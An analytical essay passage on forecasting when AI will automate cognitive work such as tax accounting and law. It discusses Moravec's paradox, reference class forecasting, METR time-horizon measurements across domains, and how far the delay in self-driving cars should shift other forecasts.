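| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
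|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 5 remembered | 25 tasks, all remembered |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, all remembered | 25 tasks, 5 remembered |

Each row and column now has 30 remembered tasks, and the correlation among them is

r = (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30) ≈ −0.67

A researcher who looked only at the remembered tasks would see strong support for the paradox, although the full set provides none. Selection could even hide the opposite pattern. Suppose there are 40 tasks in each group where people and machines agree and 10 in each group where they differ. The true correlation is then +0.6, but if researchers again remember one in five of the tasks in the agreeing groups, the correlation among the remembered tasks is about −0.11.

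This calculation shows only that forgetting could have produced the paradox. Nobody knows the real proportions, and "all tasks" is not a definite set, since anyone can invent another thousand trivial ones. Forecasters mostly care about work that employers pay people to do, which excludes noughts and crosses. Within that narrower set, tasks that people find harder might still tend to be either harder or easier for machines, and Narayanan is right that nobody has measured this properly.

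*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) at least avoids picking tasks by hand. Schaal had three AI models rate more than 19,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of about 900 occupations. They rated how much people vary at each task, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how far ahead the brain's own methods are. Management, science and engineering were rated most open to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction least. This is close to Erdil's list but conflicts with Frey and Osborne's older ranking. Schaal's scores also correlated at 0.72 with earlier estimates of which tasks a language model could speed up.

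But both sets are only estimates of what AI might do. Schaal's instructions to the models also gave debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data, so some of the agreement with Erdil may come from those instructions. Schaal suspects that pharmacy technician, one of the highest-ranked occupations, is there by mistake.

### Common sense and sudden breakthroughs

Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. When Moravec praised reasoning programs, he had in mind systems like STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well in closed settings, where the rules are fixed and complete, but break down in open ones, where almost anything may matter. Reasoning in open settings takes common sense, which, according to the paradox, is hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without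 common sense.

This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, but Moravec had largely anticipated it. In 1991 he grouped common sense with perception and said computers were a million times worse than people at both. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no information about what a bicycle is.

The proofs of 2026 don't refute Narayanan either, because mathematics has fixed rules and a computer can check a proof. He wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open fields such as law or scientific research was still very much unsolved. The Remote Labor Index offers a rough test, measuring how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that the best system did so on 2.5% of projects.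 About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. AI still fails at most of these projects, but it has improved very fast despite the open setting.

Narayanan's last objection is that the paradox gives false comfort about physical work. People used to cite computer vision as an example of something easy for humans and hard for machines. They stopped after computers suddenly became much better at recognising objects around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but researchers had to wait for graphics chips fast enough to use them. Narayanan warned that a breakthrough in robotics might come just as suddenly, and his warning looks sensible after the autumn of 2026.

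The history of computer vision counts less against Moravec than against people who quote him, since he had said that faster hardware would solve perception. It counts more against the idea that the oldest skills will be automated last. Sight is far older than writing, yet computers could name the objects in a photograph years before they could write a decent essay.

### Four explanations compared

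The arguments so far include four explanations of why some tasks are harder than others for machines. Moravec and Erdil cite evolution. Erdil also gives weight to training data, because a large supply can make up for a worse way of learning. Narayanan suggests that difficulty depends on whether a system can get quick and accurate feedback on its answers, and on whether the setting is closed or open. The table applies each explanation to driving, programming and law.

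| A task should fall early if | Driving | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| it depends little on old, vital skills | Late: seeing and moving | Early | Early for research and drafting, later for dealing with people |
| AI has far more examples than a person sees | Mixed: many ordinary miles, few rare situations | Early: huge amounts of public code | Mixed: public judgments, private client files |
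| feedback is quick and accurate | Late: a mistake may appear only on the road | Early: run the program | Late: a court may take years, and most advice never reaches one |
| the setting is closed | Late, but earlier within one mapped district | Mixed: clear for a translation, vague for a new product | Late |

All four explanations give a reason for driving to be automated late, so we can't use the delay to decide which of them is right. They also mostly agree that programming should be automated early, but they differ on law. Most of a lawyer's desk work should be automated about as early as a programmer's if evolution is what matters, but it could take much longer if feedback is, because no system can write a million legal arguments and find out at once which were good.

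Other cases don't favour any single explanation. Evolution explains why machines learn to prove theorems before they learn plumbing, but not why they recognised photographs before they wrote essays. Plentiful data explains their success with both photographs and essays. It explains research mathematics less well, since Erdil thought a shortage of good examples was the main obstacle there. Quick feedback explains the mathematics, but language models learned to write essays even though nobody can check an essay automatically. They also learned to hold a conversation about almost anything, which is about as open as a setting can be. Each explanation seems to be partly right, though a handful of well-known cases is the kind of sample that Narayanan warns against.

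### What the paradox implies about driving's delay

Moravec's paradox is a reason to discount driving's delay only if most of the delay came from seeing and moving, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. Dickmanns's vehicle drove itself on the autobahn in 1987. By 1998, Moravec estimated that following a road took only about 100 million instructions a second, roughly the mental power of a housefly. Most of the delay came after that, while engineers worked on construction zones, police signals and people behaving oddly.

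Those problems are partly perceptual, but a driver also has to understand what other people mean and guess what they will do next. Lawyers need that understanding too. If a lack of common sense delayed self-driving cars, the delay is somewhat relevant to forecasts for legal work, and the paradox is no reason to ignore it.

Developers in other domains might not have to wait for machines to acquire everyday knowledge, however. For most of the time that engineers were developing driverless cars, no language model could explain why a child might run after a ball. The builders of a legal assistant can start with a model that already knows this kind of thing.

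How much to discount the delay therefore depends on the profession. The discount should be large for programming, since programmers need no dexterity and can usually test the result. It should be smaller and much less certain for law, because feedback is slow and the work involves clients as well as documents. It should be close to zero for surgery, because surgeons rely on their eyes and hands at least as much as drivers do. These discounts apply only to the capability date.

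Moravec and Erdil explain why some work should be automated before other work, but not how many years apart. Playground measured more progress in robot control in three months of 2026 than in the year before, so mechanics' work may well be automated not long after programmers' work.

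## Which past cases should a forecast of cognitive automation be compared with?

To estimate how many years a task will take to automate, a forecaster needs past cases in which the time taken is known. The best-developed method for using such cases comes from budgeting for railways and bridges.

### Reference class forecasting

A publisher predicting a new novel's sales knows something about its author, style and plot, and about how novels usually sell. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and fellow psychologist Amos Tversky call facts about the book singular information and facts about the sales of similar books distributional information. They argue that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

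To correct this, the publisher starts with a reference class, such as novels on the same subject, and finds its average sales. She then makes her own guess about the new book and estimates how well guesses like hers predict sales, as a correlation r between 0 and 1. The corrected forecast is

forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average)

Suppose novels in the class sell 4,000 copies on average and she expects this one to sell 12,000. If she can pick the better seller from two manuscripts 80% of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If her guesses were worthless, r would be 0 and she should predict 4,000 for every book. Her range of likely sales should also stay nearly as wide as the range for the whole class, only about 8% narrower with a correlation of 0.4.

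Kahneman and Tversky had not tested this procedure systematically. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later put a simpler version into practice. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: choose a class of similar finished projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. He found that, after allowing for inflation, railways cost on average 44.7% more than their builders had estimated, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Cost estimates had not become more accurate in seventy years.

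In 2004 the British government began to require corrections based on these figures. That October, the consultants Ove Arup used the figures to review the budget for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Half of the past rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The line therefore needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

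Edinburgh eventually opened a shortened tram line in 2014 for about £776 million. The correction was clearly in the right direction and probably too small, although the line wasn't exactly the one Arup had reviewed and prices had risen. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the method's last step is to consider whether the project is more or less risky than others in its class. Flyvbjerg would accept a smaller correction only from managers with evidence that they estimate costs better than their colleagues did.

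Railways suit this method because many have been finished, and their builders made much the same mistakes each time. Flyvbjerg blames both honest optimism and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding. A forecaster who works from actual outcomes doesn't need to know which is responsible.

Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for a new and unfamiliar technology. Kahneman and Tversky cite the date of a cure for leukaemia as a prediction for which there is little or no distributional information, and the date when AI can do an accountant's job looks similar. As a partial remedy, they suggest forecasting a different quantity. The total costs of development projects in different technologies may not be comparable, but a forecaster can still compare their percentage cost overruns.

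A forecaster of automation could likewise compare how long each technology took with how long people had expected it to take. Christiano's bet on driverless cars, for example, gives a ratio of about 1.4. A reference class would need dozens of such cases, including unkept promises. Musk's promised million robotaxis have no final ratio yet, but leaving them out would make the average delay look too short.

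### One case, many classes

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) examines how the probability of an event can change with the way we classify it. A publisher forecasting sales of a new novel could compare it with other books by the author, books on the same subject or hardback novels, and each class may suggest a different figure. Kahneman and Tversky describe the choice as a trade-off. The largest class has the best statistics but includes books that are nothing like the new one. The author's earlier books are more similar but fewer, and the new one may sell better or worse than all of them.

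People usually associate the reference class problem with defining probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that rival definitions have their own versions of it, including the definition of probability as a person's degree of belief. So forecasters can't avoid the problem by saying that their number only expresses how confident they feel.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once reduces the reference class problem, but that statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. Predicting at scale helps an insurer with a million drivers more than it helps someone forecasting the arrival of AI accountants, a single event.

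### Reference class tennis

In arguments about AI, people can choose whichever class supports what they already think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls this "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, gives three examples of classes for an AI that can improve itself:

- A commenter compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%.
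- The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. Extrapolating from these, he expected the next period of growth to have a doubling time of one to two weeks.
- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which it would have been foolish to expect things to go on as before.

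Whatever happens, one of them will be able to say that it was just like the cases he chose.

Yudkowsky accepts that past cases predict well when students will finish their homework. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they usually did. He compares predicting their next essay to drawing another ball from the same barrel. But self-improving AI differs from farming and the origin of life at least as much as those differ from each other, so experiments with students don't show that comparisons among them are reliable. He had already told Hanson, in an exchange quoted in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He prefers to reason about causes, and accepts that this will produce only vague predictions.

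Hanson thinks it is far too easy to invent new theories about things we barely understand. He recommends using categories that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful on related problems. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 post, he denied that he was trying to end the discussion and proposed comparing the track records of the concepts he and Yudkowsky each relied on.

Hanson's advice is easier to follow for office work than for self-improving AI, because tax software and electronic filing are familiar technologies and researchers have decades of data on how firms adopt similar ones. Yudkowsky's objection applies more to forecasts of when AI will be able to do a professional's job, because there are no past cases of AI reaching that level to compare with.

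### Combining several comparisons

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, proposes that forecasters use several reference classes, give more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjust the result for what they know about the case. Someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might predict how much she will like it from its online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own liking for Asian food. If she has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, she should adjust her prediction, since none of those sources takes the fruit into account. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

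His example of the value of details comes from computer chips. The speed of a single processor had risen steadily for decades, so past experience suggested that it would continue to rise. It stopped rising in about 2004 because the chips used too much power and became too hot. After a reader asked whether anyone had predicted this, a researcher working for Muehlhauser looked through the industry's published plans and found that engineers had warned in 2003–2005 of obstacles they did not know how to overcome. Although the engineers understood the problem well, he found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop, and the industry's speed targets remained much too high until 2007.

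*The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) suggests that arguments over reference classes should end once people have a good enough explanation of what happened. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, schools will find ways to raise the scores without teaching children more. Factory managers in command economies behaved similarly when rewarded for output. We can ask directly whether the people being measured can manipulate the measure, without deciding whether a school is really like a shoe factory.

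The same essay makes an exception for arguments about human bias, which can apply across very different fields because they depend only on people's tendency to make a certain mistake. So carmakers may be a reasonable comparison for the optimism of AI founders, even if cars are a poor guide to the difficulty of tax law.

### An experiment with analogies

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether experts forecast better when they use past cases methodically. They wrote short accounts of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes for each. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam.

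Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others had to describe as many similar cases as they could, list how each was like and unlike the conflict, rate its similarity from 0 to 10, and say which possible outcome it matched. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to each expert's highest-rated case as the forecast.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
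| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Expert thought of one analogy | 38% |
| Expert thought of two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Experts who thought of several analogies made more accurate forecasts, but accuracy fell to 39–40% when Green and Armstrong pooled all the analogies. They tried four ways of pooling, some of which gave more weight to the most similar cases. The experts with several analogies may have had a better one to choose from, or they may just have known more. This is a mild warning about Muehlhauser's proposal, since adding weak comparisons to a good one can make a forecast worse.

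The experts also did badly when they ignored their own analogies. In 22 forecasts they chose an outcome their analogies did not support, and they were right 25% of the time, while Green and Armstrong's rule would have been right in 45% of those cases.

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to the two methods at random. They counted experts who could think of no analogy as unaided, although they report that this slightly favoured the unaided group. The experiment is some evidence that analogies help people predict what will happen, but the possible outcomes had no dates attached, so it didn't test whether analogies help with predicting timing.

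### Five comparisons for a tax accountant

Suppose someone wants to forecast when AI will do most of a tax accountant's work. They could forecast a deployment date, such as when AI systems in ordinary use will do the tasks that now take up more than half of American tax accountants' working hours, with an accountant free to review the results. The corresponding capability date is when AI can do those tasks on real client files as well as a qualified accountant.

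| Class | What it suggests | Shared with tax work | Not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | More than a decade between good demonstrations and a public service, then gradual spread | Unusual cases; liability for mistakes | Decisions within seconds; danger to life; a fleet to build |
| Safety-critical automation, such as autopilots | Machines do most routine work for decades while a person stays in charge | Regulation; a professional who answers for the result | Danger to life; expensive equipment that lasts for decades |
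| Office software | Routine work changes first, and half the market may take about twenty years to switch | The same firms, clients and documents; easy review | Older software needed explicit rules |
| AI on examinations and games | Capability can arrive suddenly, often before experts expect it | Written rules; plenty of text; many answers that someone can check | Complete, tidy questions and no client |
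| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Adoption takes several decades | Firms must reorganise their work | New wiring, machines and buildings |

The reference classes suggest very different dates. AI's exam results suggest that it may soon be able to do much of accountants' work, if it can't already. The American tax authority began accepting electronic returns in 1986, and about half of individual returns arrived that way by 2005. If AI accountancy also took 19 years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it would reach the halfway point in about 2041. American factories got half of their mechanical power from electric motors roughly forty years after the first public power stations opened, and the same delay would put the halfway point for AI accountancy in the 2060s.

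Many people first compare cognitive automation with driverless cars. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt much like the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018, when he had expected large-scale service soon. That similarity is a good reason to distrust the AI industry's confidence. It is weaker evidence about automating tasks such as tax preparation, because industries with similar moods can face different technical problems.

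The history of driverless cars deserves less weight here because the milestone requires AI to take over only a little more than half of accountants' hours. Accountants could keep the most unusual cases, such as a client with three passports and income from several countries, but a driverless taxi can't hand its passenger to a human driver whenever it meets an unusual situation on the road. Driverless cars would deserve much more weight if the milestone were AI that handles every client without an accountant.

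In safety-critical work, how long automation takes depends even more on which milestone is used. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since it opened in 1968, so automation did most of the work from the first day, but more than half a century later the trains still have an operator in the cab.

For the capability date, examinations and games probably deserve the most weight, with a correction for clients who leave out relevant information. Office software is the closest match for deployment, so 2041 is a reasonable starting point. A forecaster might move that date earlier because AI can arrive as an update to programs accountants already use. But electronic filing only changed how a return reached the tax authority, and nobody had to trust a machine's judgement about what to put in it, which might justify a later date. Electronic filing is also only one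 case, and a serious forecast would need the dates for perhaps twenty kinds of office software.

### Rules for choosing cases

The trains show why a forecaster should choose the milestone before looking for comparisons. Otherwise, people can cite the Victoria line for whichever pace they already expect, fast if they count the day when the machine did most of the work, or slow if they wait for the last operator to leave.

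Forecasters should also choose their cases before looking at how they turned out. Nobody can do this perfectly, since forecasters already know some outcomes, such as the delays to driverless cars. But a forecaster can first write down the features that matter, such as whether a professional must sign for the result, whether a reviewer can catch mistakes easily, and whether firms must buy new equipment. She or someone with no stake in the answer can then list every technology with those features before looking up the dates. Deciding in advance how much weight each case will get also helps, because the experts in Green and Armstrong's experiment did worse when they overruled their own comparisons.

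The list should include technologies that arrived earlier than forecast. Late ones are easier to remember, but several milestones in the 2022 survey of AI researchers came years ahead of the forecasts. The list should also include abandoned projects, because finished technologies alone can suggest how long success takes but not how likely it is.

Finally, cases should be chosen because they share the same causes of delay, not because they involve AI. AlphaZero and Waymo's cars both use AI, but only the cars had to gather experience on public roads. If the main obstacle in tax work is that clients hand over incomplete records, software that reads invoices is a better comparison than either. If the obstacle is partners' fear of being sued, better comparisons would be other tools that professionals were slow to trust for the same reason.

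Choosing past cases by what caused their outcomes requires knowing how much each cause mattered, which is still unclear for driving. Two careful forecasters can therefore agree on every rule for choosing cases and still disagree about whether self-driving cars belong in the reference class.

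## How much should a delay in one domain change a forecast for another?

Forecasters who include driverless cars among their comparisons still have to decide how far the delay in driving should move a forecast for tax or law. The delay is a strong reason to expect delays elsewhere if AI progress in different domains speeds up and slows down together, but hardly a reason at all if each domain advances independently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to put several domains, including driving, on one scale.

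### Nine benchmarks on one scale

METR describes an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR researcher David Rein gives examples in an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and repairing a deliberately scrambled neural network takes an engineer about eight hours.

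METR times people on such tasks, has an AI system attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so a system with a one-hour horizon should succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

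METR's original study covered only software and research tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks without running the tests again. Where the published scores were broken down by task or difficulty, METR estimated the horizon, h, and β together. Where there was only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

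Some of the human times were rough. The researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions from a set of competition mathematics problems and got 24 right. For programming puzzles, he relied on how long similar ones had taken him while preparing for job interviews, about 8 minutes for an easy puzzle and 40 for a hard one.

| Domain | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
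| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind the other desk tasks but was improving at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since they appeared in more than three quarters of a sample of failures on one of the tests. METR also found that questions about longer videos were hardly any harder for the models than questions about short ones, so a time horizon for that domain would mean little.

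Driving needed another method because there is no list of tasks to pass or fail. METR used Tesla FSD Tracker, a website where owners' reports and two tracking apps record how far a car travels before the driver has to take over. It converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a car fails at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance that it gets through t minutes without failing is e^(−t/k). This falls to one half at

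t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

A car whose driver takes over every 30 minutes on average has a horizon of about 21 minutes. Tesla's horizon was doubling about 0.6 times a year. At that rate it would become eight times as long in five years, while a horizon that doubled every four months would become about 33,000 times as long.

This comparison has serious faults as evidence that driving is a poor guide to desk work. Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR had no usable figures from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead of Tesla. The driving figures also came from ordinary roads, while nearly all the others came from benchmarks. A benchmark is usually easy to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar tasks, and its designers may have picked a subject where they expected progress soon. Rein accepts that AI developers' focus on software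 can make their systems look more capable than they are at other work. If METR could have measured how long an AI system handles a real client's affairs before a lawyer steps in, driving might have looked less unusual.

### The same measurements in late 2026

Software has the best record since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated that models' time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so changing the tasks shortened that estimate by about a fifth, although most of the models were the same.

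The larger test soon became too easy for the best models too. In May, METR warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months.

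The new tests also included some tasks that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. Deciding whether a legal client should settle is more like these tasks than like debugging a program.

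AI models have kept improving at computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, as 72.6%, up from 65.7% for its predecessor. Astra's running time of roughly 40 minutes per task can't be used to extend METR's series, which is based on the time a person would need.

The most visible recent figures for driving are counts of cars, cities and miles. A company can raise all three by adding cars, even if no car drives further between mistakes. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes Tesla up to the middle of 2025, not self-driving today.

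Some evidence from real office work now brings the two domains closer together. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI on their own staff's work. He compares the models' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete successfully 80% of the time, with the horizon expected from their benchmark scores. The expected horizon is 33 times the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. OpenAI's observed horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

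The exact ratios depend on how Naam converts benchmark scores into task lengths, and he had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar on a smaller scale. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. So a forecaster who compares software's benchmark trend with Tesla's road record is partly comparing test scores with performance in real use.

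The doublings may not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further and argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another.

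ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time of software's time horizon always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that software's horizon doubles faster than it used to, but not that one doubling in software equals one in driving.

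### Do surprises come together?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single score is a useful summary only if models that do well on some tests tend to do well on the others, a pattern called a general factor. The factor doesn't explain everything. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject and gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 167. Differences among a few of the best models can't show how strong the general factor is across all models. The index also doesn't cover driving, so even a very strong general factor would not connect driving to law or accountancy.

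A strong general factor would also be weaker evidence than it seems. Newer AI models do better than older ones at almost everything, for reasons such as larger training runs, so performance in different domains would be correlated even if delays in those domains were unrelated. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age, but we don't conclude that a ten-year-old with unusually small feet knows few words. Whether a delay in one domain should change the forecast for another depends on whether domains tend to fall behind their forecasts together.

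Past forecasts provide mixed evidence. The errors in the 2016 survey of AI researchers largely cancelled out, which suggests that the shared part of the error was small. The misses in the 2022 survey were all milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, which suggests a large shared part, but too little time has passed for any milestone to be late. In the 2016 survey, the milestones that arrived early were mostly in language and code, while laundry was late. If that pattern holds, the delay in automating driving should change a forecast for robot plumbers more than one for AI accountants.

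However, the groups may be merging. When engineers wrote driving software from scratch, their setbacks had little effect on anyone building a legal research tool. Language models now control robots and draft contracts, so an unexpected slowdown in training them could delay both. Surprises may therefore be more closely linked across domains in the next ten years than in the last ten.

### A model of shared and separate errors

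A simple model shows how much depends on this. For each domain, divide the time that automation actually took by the time someone had forecast, and take the logarithm. The result is 0 if the forecast was exactly right, positive if automation was late and negative if it was early. Taking twice as long as forecast and taking half as long then count as errors of equal size. Suppose that the result for domain i is

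ln(actual time / forecast time) = u + eᵢ

where u is the shared error, which is the same in every domain, and eᵢ is the domain-specific error. Before seeing any cases, we expect both to be zero on average. The shared error has variance s² and the domain-specific error has variance d², and they are independent of each other.

Now one domain turns out to have an error of x. Some of x is probably shared and some is probably peculiar to that domain. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the shared error is

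x × s² / (s² + d²)

The fraction s² / (s² + d²) is also the correlation between the errors of any two domains. The calculation has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for the new novel's sales, with zero as the class average.

Suppose that driverless cars took three times as long as forecast, so that x = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the two variances are equal, half of x is shared, and other forecasts should be multiplied by 3^(1/2), or about 1.7. If s² is only a quarter of d², the shared fraction is one fifth and the multiplier is 3^(1/5), or about 1.25. A forecast that AI will take over most tax work in ten years becomes about 17 years in the first case and 12.5 in the second. Multiplying by three would be correct only if there were no domain-specific errors.

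With more cases, the estimate of the shared error becomes

(sum of the observed errors) × s² / (n × s² + d²)

where n is the number of cases. Add three invented technologies to driving, one that arrived exactly on time and two that took half as long as forecast. Their errors are 0, −0.69 and −0.69, so the sum for all four is about −0.29. With equal variances we divide this by five, and the multiplier is about 0.94. The ten-year forecast for tax work is now slightly under nine and a half years, even though driving is still in the sample and still took three times as long as expected.

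| Cases observed | Multiplier if s² = d² | Multiplier if s² = d²/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, three times the forecast | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| Driving, one on time and two in half the forecast time | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The threefold overrun is only an illustration. Christiano's even-odds bet gave a ratio of about 1.4, which implies a multiplier of about 1.2 with equal variances and 1.07 with the smaller shared error. The choice of driving forecast can therefore matter as much as the choice of variances. An even-odds date is the better input because a forecast in the model is a date as likely to be too early as too late, and a chief executive's promise may never have been meant that way. The bet concerned services that people could hail, so these multipliers apply to other deployment dates, and adjusting a forecast of capability would require a ratio from a capability forecast.

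One case also does very little to narrow the range of possible dates. Suppose s and d are both 0.7, so a typical error of either sort is a factor of about two. After the threefold overrun in driving, the central forecast for tax work moves from ten years to 17, but the range with an 80% chance of containing the true date runs from about 6 years to about 52. Most of that width comes from the error specific to tax work, which evidence from driving cannot reduce.

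### Picking driving because it was late

The formula for one case is correct only if the forecaster would have looked at that case whatever its outcome. Suppose that there are ten new technologies and no shared error, so that a delay in one is no reason to expect a delay in another. Each has its own error, again typically a factor of about two. Some will be early and some late, and someone who wants a cautionary tale will choose the latest. With ten draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The latest technology will therefore have an error of about

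1.54 × 0.7 ≈ 1.08

and e^1.08 is about 2.9. The cautionary tale will usually be of a technology that took around three times as long as forecast, although nothing was wrong with forecasts in general. If the storyteller assumes equal variances and applies the formula, every other forecast becomes 1.7 times as long, when it should not have changed. Searching more widely makes matters worse, because the latest of fifty technologies would typically take almost five times as long as forecast.

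Driving would probably be a popular comparison even if every family had owned a self-driving car by 2020, because it was one of the first large jobs that companies tried to hand over to modern machine learning. So the bias from choosing driving because it was late is smaller than the full calculation suggests. But an early success would have led people to a different conclusion, and many who now cite driving would have looked for another example.

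### When the other domain has its own record

Evidence from automated driving is most useful to a forecaster who knows almost nothing about AI's progress in the profession being forecast. Once that profession has its own record, the record reflects both the forecast error it shares with driving and the error specific to the profession, while driving is evidence only about the shared error.

To see how much difference this makes, keep s and d at 0.7 and the threefold overrun in driving. On that evidence alone, the multiplier for tax work is 1.73. Now suppose that several years of measurements suggest that AI for tax work is exactly on schedule, give or take a factor of 1.5. The forecaster should average the two estimates, giving each a weight in proportion to one divided by its variance. The variance is about 0.74 for the estimate from driving and 0.16 for the estimate from the tax measurements,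 so driving gets a weight of

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.74) ≈ 0.18

The multiplier falls from 1.73 to 1.73^0.18, or about 1.1. The ten-year forecast becomes eleven years instead of 17.

Forecasters of AI for programming already work largely from its own record. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reconsidered his forecasts in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had found that METR's software horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but without the large jump he had thought possible. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used the same series to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, a new model's horizon was estimated at around 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too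 conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but the working week that Faisal reports for November is about 40 hours. Allowing for the delay in driving would have lowered Cotra's forecast and made it less accurate.

Christiano lost his bet on self-driving cars, but he had much more to base a forecast on for AI, which he had thought about for thousands of hours. In July 2023 he gave a 30% chance that, within ten years, AI would have as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. He wrote that driving and other things that had taken surprisingly long had lowered his forecast, but not below 30%.

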